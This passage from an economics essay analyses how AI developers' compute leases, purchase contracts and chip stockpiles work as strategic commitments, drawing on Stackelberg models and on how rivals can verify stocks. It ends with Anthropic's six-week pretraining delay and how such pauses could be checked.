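Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, prove a general version. The leader first chooses one of several ranges of quantities, then picks a quantity within it at the same time as the follower picks its own. If the ranges cover every possible quantity without overlapping, the leader earns at least its lowest Cournot profit and at most its Stackelberg profit.

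A partial commitment can be worse than none if the options have gaps. In one example, unit costs fall as output rises, and the leader must commit either to quantities from 1/8 to 1/3 or to quantities outside that band. Its Cournot quantity, 5/11, is outside the band, but if it chooses that option, the follower may expect it to produce only 1/8 and so produce a great deal itself. The leader's best reply would then be inside the band it has given up, and the nearest good alternative is 1/8, as the follower expected. To avoid this, the leader settles for 1/3 and earns about a third less than in the Cournot outcome.

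This can happen only if each firm responds strongly to the other. Bizzotto and colleagues show that it can happen if the product of the slopes of the two best responses is more than one half. In the running example the product is a quarter, and no set of options would leave A with less than 36.

Some costs can be recovered only by leaving the market, for example by handing back a whole data centre. Suppose A holds 9 units that it can't resell one at a time, but it can recover 60 by closing down. Although that is only 6.67 per unit, which is below 7.5, B can now do better than sell 4.5 units for a profit of 20.25. Suppose B builds 15 units that it can't resell. If B sells them all, A can earn at most 56.25 by staying, so it prefers to leave and take the 60. B then has the market to itself and earns 45.

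A might instead stay and hope that B cuts its sales to 10.5, in which case A's 9 units would bring in 94.5. But B would then lose almost 70 on its investment, so it wouldn't have built 15 units unless it expected A to leave. If A follows that reasoning, it leaves. Bagwell and Ramey analyse this strategy, in which a newcomer captures the market with a large investment, in *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (1996). They find that an established firm typically has to hold less capacity to prevent it, and less still when leaving would save the firm more, so a large stock can be a weakness if its owner could avoid much of its cost by leaving.

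### Whose decision becomes final first

The resale value that matters is what A could recover when B makes a decision that is expensive to reverse. Suppose A orders 9 units with a right to a full refund, and B is about to build a plant that it can't resell. If A's refund right expires before B builds, B sees that A is committed and builds 4.5 units.

If B decides first, the roles are reversed. B can build 9 units, knowing that A will respond by keeping 4.5 and returning the rest. B earns the leader's 40.5 and A earns 20.25. An order that A can cancel after B has committed therefore gives A no lead, and B can become the leader instead.

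The same lease can therefore look firm or flexible to a rival, depending on how far ahead the rival is planning. If a developer has to give 90 days' notice to end its lease, a rival setting next month's prices can treat the developer's capacity as fixed. A rival deciding whether to start a data centre that will take two years to build can't, because the developer could end the lease long before the data centre opens.

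Equipment also commits its owner only until it wears out. In *Exit Barriers Are Entry Barriers* (1980), the economists Curtis Eaton and Richard Lipsey argued that an established firm may have to replace its equipment early to keep newcomers out. If A bought all its chips at once and they last four years, a rival that needs two years to build could start two years in and enter just as A's chips wear out. To prevent this, A must have bought or ordered replacements before the rival starts building. Contracts for future chips let a developer do that without scrapping working equipment.

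Saloner's *The Role of Obsolescence and Inventory Costs in Providing Commitment* (1986) examines a second effect of obsolescence. If stock will be worth little next year, its owner has less reason to hold it back this year. New generations of chips may therefore make an existing fleet a stronger commitment, but for a shorter time.

### The SpaceX leases

Anthropic's leases from SpaceX show that the headline value of a compute deal can be far larger than the amount the buyer is committed to pay. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The deal later grew, and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts the agreements signed between May and October at up to $120.5 billion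 through 2029.

Anthropic's filings describe a somewhat firmer arrangement than SpaceX's prospectus did. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of those filings, reports that neither side can give notice until initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, it would pay no more than about $19 billion from December through May. That is less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion, so a rival planning for 2028 should give the larger figure little weight.

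Whether Anthropic will leave is in dispute. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* that Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the leases would not continue beyond mid-2027. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, first replied that the company would be happy to have the computing power back, then said Anthropic had told him it would very probably want much more. Both sides have an interest in what they say, since Anthropic may want a lower rent and SpaceX got about a third of its third-quarter revenue from Anthropic.

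SpaceX can also end the leases, which weakens them further as a commitment by Anthropic. In the running example nobody can take A's stock away, but Anthropic's rivals have to consider that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, might decide to use the chips itself. Google's agreement with SpaceX, worth $920 million a month until June 2029, has a different exit condition. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google could leave or take fewer chips at a lower fee if SpaceX missed a delivery date in September.

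The clearest case of a developer giving compute back comes from a SemiAnalysis report, relayed by Parekh. It said that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, and that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. At that price the cluster would bring in about $2.2 billion a year if fully rented. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would be about $37 billion a year at full delivery, so the returned chips are a small part of the total.

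The chips Anthropic is dropping will still exist, though the sceptic can fairly say that Anthropic no longer wants them. Their next tenant may also use them to sell AI services. A rival that ignored Anthropic's stock because Anthropic could give it up would then face the same computing power, controlled by another firm. In the running example, suppose A keeps 6.75 of its 9 units and passes the other 2.25 to a third firm that sells to the same customers. B still faces 9 units, so its best response is still 4.5.

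This reply to the sceptic depends on whether the stock added to the total. If the third firm would otherwise have bought 2.25 new units, the resold units only replace those. The reply is strongest when suppliers have already expanded to meet A's order and the chips have no good use outside AI.

### What falling rents do

The market rent determines how much a developer can recover by subletting. Parekh cites the data firm Ornn's index of completed rental deals, in which rents for three Nvidia chips had fallen from their peaks by late November. If a startup had signed a one-year lease at the peak and had to keep paying, subletting at the new market rent would recover only part of its payments.

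| Chip leased at its peak rent | Fall in rent | Sunk share of remaining rent | Most A would sell in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, mid-October | 24% | 24% | 7.9 |
| H200, early November | 16% | 16% | 7.3 |
| B200, early November | 9% | 9% | 6.7 |

Within about six weeks, a lease whose cost had been fully recoverable came to have enough sunk cost to support most of the commitment in the example. These figures are upper limits on what a tenant can recover, because they assume that the tenant finds a replacement immediately and pays no broker. The Information reported that some startups were already trying to rent out surplus servers.

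The date of signing matters as much as the length of the lease. B200 rents in November were still 48% higher than in late August. A developer that had signed in August could sublet at a profit, so none of its rent was sunk. Whenever it used the chips itself, it gave up the higher rent that someone else would have paid. A shortage makes a transferable stock more valuable to its owner but less effective as a commitment, and a glut does the opposite.

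The calculation in the table keeps B's unit cost at 12, but a general fall in rents would lower B's cost too. A's largest believable stock would then be (30 + B's cost − 2*r*)/3.

| What changes | B pays per unit | A recovers per unit | Most A will sell | B sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Only A's stock loses value | 12 | 8 | 8.67 | 4.67 |
| All compute becomes cheaper | 8 | 8 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
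| All compute becomes cheaper and A must sell at a discount | 8 | 6 | 8.67 | 6.67 |

In the third row, a third of what A paid is sunk, but A has gained no lead over B because it can still sell a unit for exactly what B would have to pay for one. A's advantage comes from a gap between the price at which it can sell compute and the price at which B can buy it. Sunk cost alone is therefore an unreliable guide to how strongly a stockpile will affect rivals.

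SpaceX offered the returned H200s at $5, about 23% below the market rent of $6.53, which gives a rough idea of this gap. If A could recover 77% of what B had to pay, it could commit to about 7.9 units. Some of the discount probably reflects an expectation that rents will fall further by early 2027, in which case the true gap is smaller. A rival could also rent the discounted chips itself, which would eliminate the gap.

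SpaceX had also cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Musk disputed that rents were falling generally. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him as saying that they were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters. SpaceX gains if customers believe this, but it is plausible, because training a large model needs many chips that can exchange data quickly. If he is right, the leading developers could still sublet their best clusters at full price. Startups with small surpluses would be left with a sunk cost, and they are the least able to influence anyone.

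### How fast chips lose value

An owner can recover money from its chips only as long as someone wants them, and people in the industry disagree about how long that is. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years, given that Nvidia replaces its products every two or three years. Defenders of the longer estimates reply that companies move older chips to less demanding work. The companies' own estimates moved in opposite directions at the start of 2025, when Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five and Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

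A chip's loss of value matters for commitment only to the extent that it exceeds the value of the use the owner has had. Suppose a chip can work for six years, so that five sixths of its output remains after one year. If it then sells for five sixths of its original price, its owner has paid for a year's use and has no sunk cost. If buyers instead expect it to be worthless after three years, it sells for two thirds of the original price. Each remaining unit of output then has a resale value of 9.6 instead of 12, and A could commit to selling 7.6 units. After two years the resale value would be 6, low enough to commit A to the full 9.

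| Age of chip | Resale value if the price falls evenly over six years | Resale value if it falls evenly over three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 9.6 |
| 2 years | 12 | 6 |

The critics' view of depreciation therefore supports the case for commitment, while the companies' view supports the sceptic. But if prices fall quickly because new chips are much better, a rival that buys them also pays less per unit of output, which weakens A's commitment for the reason given above.

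Rents in November 2026 somewhat supported the slower estimate. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), which reposts figures from the news service Cailianshe, lists the H200 at $6.53 an hour, the B200 at $9.07 and the B300 at $10.87. The oldest, the H200, still earned 60% as much as the newest, the B300. But a shortage had been keeping all of these rents up, so an owner can't infer from them what an H200 will earn once supply catches up. The B300's rent had also fallen furthest from its peak.

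Lenders have been unwilling to rely on the chips' future value alone. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary by Augment, reports that Broadcom was to support the chips' value at the end of the lease. If the chips are worth little by then, much of the loss would fall on Broadcom. Anthropic's commitment comes from the rent, which it has to pay whatever the chips would sell for afterwards.

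In October 2026, owners of new data centres had very low sunk costs, at least on paper, because they could rent the capacity to others. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that building a megawatt of AI capacity costs $8.6–11.4 million a year when spread over five years. Customers on five-year contracts paid $9.7–18.7 million a year per megawatt, and those on three- to six-month contracts paid about $40 million. Even at the lowest of these rents, an owner that stopped using its data centre and rented it out could recover at least 85% of the construction cost, before power and other running costs.

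An owner would be committed to the full 9 units only if rents fell to 62.5% of cost, or between $5.4 million and $7.1 million a megawatt. That is 27–45% below the cheapest five-year contract and more than 80% below the short-term rate. Until rents fall about that far, the sceptic has the stronger argument about owned chips, because low running costs give the owner a reason to keep the chips switched on, but not necessarily to use them for its own models.

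### Contracts that a developer cannot cancel

The sceptic's case is weakest for long purchase contracts. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases and owed much of it regardless of how much its customers used its services. Those customers could often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warned investors that it had to expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it might have to lower its prices.

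B will take A's stock seriously only if A is in this position. If demand for Anthropic's products falls short of expectations, its compute bill stays the same, so each extra sale is worth making at almost any price that covers the cost of serving it. A rival planning to undercut Anthropic therefore has to expect it to compete hard for customers.

An amended filing on November 2 put Anthropic's commitments of every kind at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing. Cape Fear Advisors quote a passage stating that about $213.8 billion of this was subject to termination rights or to conditions that had not yet been met. The other 76% had neither. Many of the conditions concern suppliers, which may first need to raise money or find a building. For example, a $34.9 billion commitment ends if the cloud company Lambda fails to secure a lease. Anthropic can't cancel such a contract at will, but its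 rivals still have reason to doubt that all the capacity will arrive.

Nearly all of the conditional part is due after September 2027. Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year before that, and only $4.3 billion of it carried conditions or termination rights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the total had risen to $900.9 billion by November 10, with about half due by the end of 2030. So Anthropic's overall commitments were growing even as it prepared to return old chips.

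These contracts are a firm commitment only if Anthropic can't transfer the capacity to someone else. A buyer with a five-year contract at $18.7 million a megawatt, if free to sublet, could have charged short-term rents of $40 million in October, more than twice what it paid. The rules on transfer would then matter far more than the length of the contract. A supplier might also agree to end a contract early when it has other customers waiting, much as the third party in Schelling's house example might release the buyer from his bet. The supplier would have much less reason to agree in a glut, when the developer most wants to get out.

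The sunk shares below are rough estimates. The last column keeps B's unit cost at 12.

| Holding | Sunk share | Most A would sell in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre re-let at the cheapest five-year rate of October 2026 | 0–15% | 6 to 7.2 |
| B200 lease signed in late August 2026 and sublet in November | None | 6 |
| B300 lease signed at the October peak and sublet in November | 24% | 7.9 |
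| SpaceX lease ended in March 2027 on 90 days' notice, with 27 months left | 11% | 6.9 |
| Firm purchase contract without the right to sublet | 100% | 14, though A would choose 9 |

A fall in resale prices increases the sunk share only for holders who have to resell. If rents fell by another 20%, a tenant that had leased a B300 at the peak would recover about 61% of its rent by subletting it, which would commit the tenant to all 9 units if its rivals' costs stayed the same. The estimate for the SpaceX lease would not change, because Anthropic can return those chips to the landlord without finding a new tenant.

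### Paying to keep options open

A developer choosing between these contracts has to weigh influence over rivals against the risk of being wrong about demand or prices. The draft paper *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (Ruble, 2016) models a firm that can buy part of its capacity early and the rest later. To apply this to the running example, suppose a unit costs 12 today and will cost 4 or 20 next year, with equal chances. B buys next year.

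| A's plan | A's expected profit |
|---|---|
| Buy nothing until next year | 43.1 |
| Buy 9 units now and no more later | 40.5 |
| Buy 5 units now, and more next year if the price falls | 43.8 |

Committing to everything now is the worst of the three plans because A can't take advantage of a low price later. If the price could move by no more than about 6.4 in either direction, buying 9 now would be better than waiting. Ruble credits Barbara Spencer and James Brander with showing that a leader who must choose between committing now and waiting will wait if uncertainty is large enough. Giovanni Maggi showed that a leader who can also buy later should still commit to some amount now, unless costs might rise so far that nobody would produce. A non-refundable deposit can commit the leader in the same way as an early purchase.

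Anthropic's plan for its own data centres, which it calls Anthropic Direct, resembles the third row. Cape Fear Advisors describe the company as securing buildings and power early but delaying commitments to buy chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". In the third quarter of 2026 it also used $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under long contracts. A developer trying to convince its rivals that it could not turn back would prefer a long contract, which is cheaper and harder to leave. Anthropic may have had no choice, since it needed the capacity at once, but it was still buying compute for use.

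## Whether rivals can see and check the stock

A contract that A cannot cancel changes B's plans only if B knows about it. Most models of stockpiling assume that B sees A's stock exactly. B cannot rely on A's word, because A wants B to believe it has 9 units whether or not it does. In theory, even a small error in what B sees can remove A's lead, although people in experiments mostly behave as if A still had it.

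### How a small error can remove the lead

Earlier models assumed that one player moves first and that the other sees that move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first mover but relaxed the assumption of perfect observation.

Suppose B gets a reading of A's stock that is right 99% of the time, and any reading can occur whatever A holds. If B is certain that A has 9 units, it sells 4.5 whatever the reading, because it treats any reading other than 9 as an error. But then A can secretly produce 6.75 instead and earn 45.56 rather than 40.5, since B will still sell 4.5. B can foresee this, so it can't be certain that A has 9. The same reasoning rules out every quantity except A's best response to B's sales, so each sells 6 units. Bagwell concluded that the slightest noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

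If A could get a refund, it would be tempted to cut back to the same 6.75 units, but here it doesn't need one because it never bought the rest. Sunk cost stops A from reducing its stock after B has looked, but A could still have bought less than B thinks.

The argument holds only if errors of every size are possible. If B's reading could be off by 5% but never by 25%, B would not mistake 6.75 units for 9, and A could cheat only by a small amount. The argument also assumes that each firm settles on one choice (a pure strategy) rather than randomizing among several.

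### Why small errors may not matter

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's result depends on that second assumption. If firms can randomize, his game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

Suppose A can store only 6 or 9 units, B can sell only 6 or 4.5, and B's reading of A's stock is right 90% of the time. In this equilibrium, A stores 9 units 90% of the time and 6 the rest of the time. If B reads 9, it sells 4.5. If B reads 6, the reading is equally likely to be right or wrong, so B does equally well selling 6 or 4.5, and it sells 4.5 a third of the time. Because A sometimes stores only 6, B has a reason to act on the reading, which it didn't have when it was certain that A had stored 9.

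| Accuracy of B's reading | How often A stores 9 | How often B sells 4.5 after reading 6 | A earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 40.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 33% | 39.6 |
| 80% | 80% | Never | 37.8 |
| Below 80% | Never | Never | 36 |

A loses little if 1% or even 10% of readings are wrong, but once more than 20% are wrong, only the Cournot outcome remains.

With more accurate readings, the Cournot outcome and one near Stackelberg are both equilibria, so theorists have to explain why firms would reach one and not the other. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a rule that selects the one near Stackelberg. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, with several leaders and followers, small noise almost always leaves at least one of the noise-free outcomes roughly unchanged.

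Randomizing would be an odd business strategy, but B's uncertainty about A can have the same effect. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, reconsidered Bagwell's argument in the case where the leader knows something its follower doesn't. If B doesn't know A's unit cost exactly, it can't be sure how much A will store. An unexpected reading of A's stock might well be accurate, so B has reason to respond to it.

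Let λ be the share of the variation in B's readings that comes from real differences in A's stock, with the rest coming from error. If A's costs and the errors both follow a bell curve, A stores 18/(3 − λ) units on average. The same formula applies if B instead sees A's stock exactly with probability λ and otherwise sees nothing. The table gives the figures for this second case.

| Chance that B sees A's stock | A stores | B sells | A earns |
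|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 25% | 6.55 | 5.73 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 5.4 | 38.9 |
| 75% | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 100% | 9 | 4.5 | 40.5 |

If B has a 50% chance of seeing the stock, A keeps almost two thirds of its gain from leading. Gaps in B's information therefore reduce this gain less than Bagwell's result might suggest, as long as B knows when it has seen nothing. A developer's rivals are also unsure of its costs and the demand for its products, so they have reason to pay attention to imperfect evidence.

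### When looking costs something

B might also have to pay to see A's stock. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) models a follower that sees the leader's move only if it pays a small amount. If B is sure that A has 9 units, it won't pay anything to confirm it. A can then cheat without B noticing, so no pure-strategy equilibrium gives the Stackelberg outcome, however small the cost.

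Randomizing helps again if A can store only 6 or 9 units. Suppose looking costs B 0.225. In one equilibrium, A stores 6 units one time in ten, B looks half the time, and B sells 4.5 if it hasn't looked. A still earns the full 40.5 on average, because storing 6 units earns it 45 when B doesn't look and 36 when B does.

This solution fails if A can choose any quantity. For any given chance that B looks, one quantity then earns A the most, so A has no reason to vary its choice. B can work out that quantity without looking, so B doesn't pay to look, and the firms return to 6 units each. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy prove this for many standard games, including the quantity market, but also find that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes.

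The problem is milder for AI developers than the theory implies, because they have other reasons to watch one another. A company that already studies its competitors' filings to plan its hiring or prices can learn about their compute without extra work.

The value of commitment also depends on what B pays to see. In a contest for a prize, commitment loses all its value if B must pay to see how much effort A has made, because B can predict the effort and so has no reason to pay. Commitment can keep its full value if B pays a small enough amount to see how effective the effort turned out to be, which depends partly on luck. Spending on compute resembles effort, and a trained model's test results resemble effectiveness. A rival therefore has more reason to pay for information about a competitor's models than for a count of its chips.

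### What people did in experiments

Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's prediction with students in Berlin in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. The leader chose between a Stackelberg move and a Cournot move. The follower received a signal about that choice, then chose between two replies. In one group the signal was always right. In the others, participants drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether it would be right, so everybody knew how reliable it was. Each participant kept the same role throughout and met a new opponent every round.

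| Accuracy of the signal | Rounds | Leaders | Chose the Stackelberg move in the first round | Chose it in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 90% | 5 | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Bagwell's theory fit the results best in the first round with a 90% accurate signal, when most leaders gave up their advantage. With experience, leaders learned that they could rely on followers to mostly take the signal at face value, and they moved towards the Stackelberg outcome. Of the 212 signals in the noisy games that indicated the Stackelberg move, followers replied to only 16 with the Cournot move.

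By the end, almost every leader committed when the signal was 99% accurate, a larger share than when it was perfect. Huck and Müller think participants in the perfect-signal group got bored with such a simple game and started trying other things.

The experiment did not test the hardest case for commitment, in which the signal is wrong more than a quarter of the time. With these payoffs, the equilibrium near Stackelberg disappears only when the signal is that poor. Each player also had only two choices, and Huck and Müller expected that with more, play might settle between the Stackelberg and Cournot outcomes.

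Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, tested the other kind of uncertainty, in which followers either saw the leader's quantity exactly or saw nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see the quantity, as the theory predicts, but they gained less than predicted. The working-paper version reports that leaders did not fully exploit their position and that informed followers tended to choose somewhat more than their best response. Even a small excess can erase the leader's advantage. In the running example, if B answered 9 units with 5 instead of 4.5, A would earn 36, the same as in the Cournot outcome.

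### What outsiders can check at an AI developer

No outside check measures an AI developer's stock as directly as a signal in these experiments. Rivals have to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What rivals can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and permits | Where a data centre is, how large it is and roughly how much power it can use | Who uses the chips and what kind they are |
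| Company filings | Spending, contract lengths and some rights to cancel | How many chips the money buys and what they are for |
| Location checks on chips | How far a chip can be from a known server | What the chip is computing |
| Inspection or monitoring equipment | Potentially, what the chips are doing | Whether the developer has other chips elsewhere |
| Outside evaluators | How capable the models they test are | What the developer has not shown them |

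Buildings are the easiest part to see. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI began publishing a database of large data centres that estimates their power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. But power is only a rough guide to output, because newer chips produce more from the same power. On Matsuoka's figures, a site that could supply 9 units of output with Nvidia's Rubin chips could supply only about 4.1 with older H100s. A rival that knew the power supply but not the type of chip could not tell a Stackelberg leader from a firm below the Cournot level.

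Satellite pictures also don't reliably show who controls the chips. Someone counting buildings might credit SpaceX with the capacity that Anthropic leases from it. If Anthropic ended the lease, the capacity would pass to another user, but the building would look the same from above.

Filings are better on this point because they describe contracts. Anthropic's November filing showed how much of its commitments carried termination rights or unmet conditions. A rival can use such a document to judge how much of a stock its holder could give up, which a photograph would not reveal. Securities law also penalizes false statements. But filings come out at intervals, and private companies don't have to publish them. Filings also give amounts in dollars, so a rival has to guess the price per chip to estimate the quantity.

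A server can check a chip's location by sending it a signed request and timing the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone has copied the secret key with which it signs. The method can help show that a chip has not left a region, but not whose models run on it.

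Checking how the stock is used requires more access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) described six largely separate approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. It concluded that states could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under pressure. The approaches were meant for agreements between states, and a developer has less reason to let a competitor's inspectors into its data centres.

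### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

An evaluator that sees confidential evidence and publishes only its conclusion could be enough for commitment. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, applies its results on partial commitment to a mediator who tells the follower something about the leader's action. Suppose a trusted auditor in the running example reports whether A holds at least 9 units, but not the exact number. A then stores exactly 9 to get the favourable report, B sells 4.5, and A earns the full 40.5.

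The closest real case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks and roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal figures for benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

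METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, so a rival that counted only Anthropic's chips would have missed it.

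Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and used it on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had needed less secrecy. It stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

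This is a partial attestation because the public gets an outsider's judgement without most of the evidence, but it is worth more than Anthropic's word alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company exceeded that figure. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

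In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. In May, METR had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

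In this case, Anthropic's public wording made its progress look slower than the private figures suggested. A company trying to intimidate its rivals would have made its progress look faster. The wording was more likely meant to reassure regulators and the public. An evaluator can correct the record whether a company overstates or understates its progress.

The assessment is still far less precise than the auditor's report in the example. Its range runs from 1.1 to 2.9 years' worth of progress at Anthropic's old pace over the next year, and the two ends could call for quite different responses from a rival. METR also measured a rate of improvement on certain tasks, without unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. A rival could therefore learn from the assessment that Anthropic was speeding up, but little about which finished systems Anthropic was holding back.

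### Threats and promises need different checks

A developer can threaten rivals with its stock only if they believe the stock exists. If the cost is sunk, they can infer that the developer will want to use it. The developer wants rivals to know about the stock, and it can publish contracts or invite an auditor to convince them.

A rival can rely on a promise of restraint only if it can check how capacity is used. Suppose A has 9 units of capacity and promises to sell only 4.5. Proving that the capacity exists makes the promise less believable. B needs to know that half of the capacity will stay idle and that A has no more elsewhere. Current verification methods support threats better than promises of restraint, because buildings and contracts are much easier to check than what chips are doing.

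A threat also requires that A be unable to sell off its stock, while a promise requires that A be unable to use more than it promised or to buy more. The four combinations below therefore refer to undoing the threat in one column and undoing the restraint in the other.

| | A threat to sell a lot | A promise to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable, hard to undo | B sells less, and A earns up to 40.5 | B can rely on it |
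| Checkable, easy to undo | B ignores whatever A would rather resell | B can rely on it only if it keeps checking and can respond in time |
| Not checkable, hard to undo | B may sell 6 even if A has 9, so A earns only 27 | A holds back, but B may not believe it |
| Not checkable, easy to undo | B ignores it | B ignores it |

Even a credible promise to sell less can lower A's profit if A makes it alone. When B believes that A will sell 4.5 units instead of 6, B's best response rises from 6 units to 6.75. B's increase offsets half of A's cut, so total sales fall by only 0.75 units, and A's profit drops from 36 to about 30.4.

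If both firms held back to 4.5 units, each would earn 40.5. In an ordinary market this would be a cartel, but the same arithmetic applies to an agreement to slow down for safety. Either firm could raise its profit to 45.56 by secretly selling 6.75 units. Suppose that once one firm discovers cheating, both return to 6 units permanently. If future profits lose half their value with each year of delay, perhaps because the competition may be over by then, the agreement holds only if cheating is discovered within about 11 months. If they lose 90% a year, the limit falls to about three months, so firms in a faster race have to check each other more often.

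Some of the race models also find that a joint pause is easier to sustain when each firm quickly sees what the other is doing. Anthropic has accepted the point in principle. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company thinks a pause would need the leading developers to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted the call for a pause was genuine.

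### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a promise of this kind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the company's model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

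Anthropic can't get back the weeks that have already passed, but the delay doesn't restrict what it does afterwards. In January it could train faster, rent more chips or start a larger run. Rivals also can't easily check the delay from outside. A data centre that isn't pretraining a new model can serve customers or run experiments, so rivals would learn little from a satellite picture. The delay is also only six weeks, much shorter than the interval between many company filings.

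Evaluators inside the company could provide better evidence. If they could confirm when a training run started and how much compute it used, rivals would have evidence of use without seeing the company's methods. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators with access like an employee's. It would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself and govern the pace of frontier development. A legal speed limit would make restraint harder to undo, because a developer could not lift the limit as soon as a competitor caught up.

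Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree on how much the delay matters. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would cut its lead by almost half. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7% of the six weeks.

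The two figures measure different things. A company that delays can lose much of its lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives, because other developers keep working. The group's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* defined pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed across a whole jurisdiction. By that standard, one developer's delay achieves little unless others join it. Fudan University's summary of a proposal for a collective pause gives the same reason for requiring developers in several countries to stop together, subject to verification.

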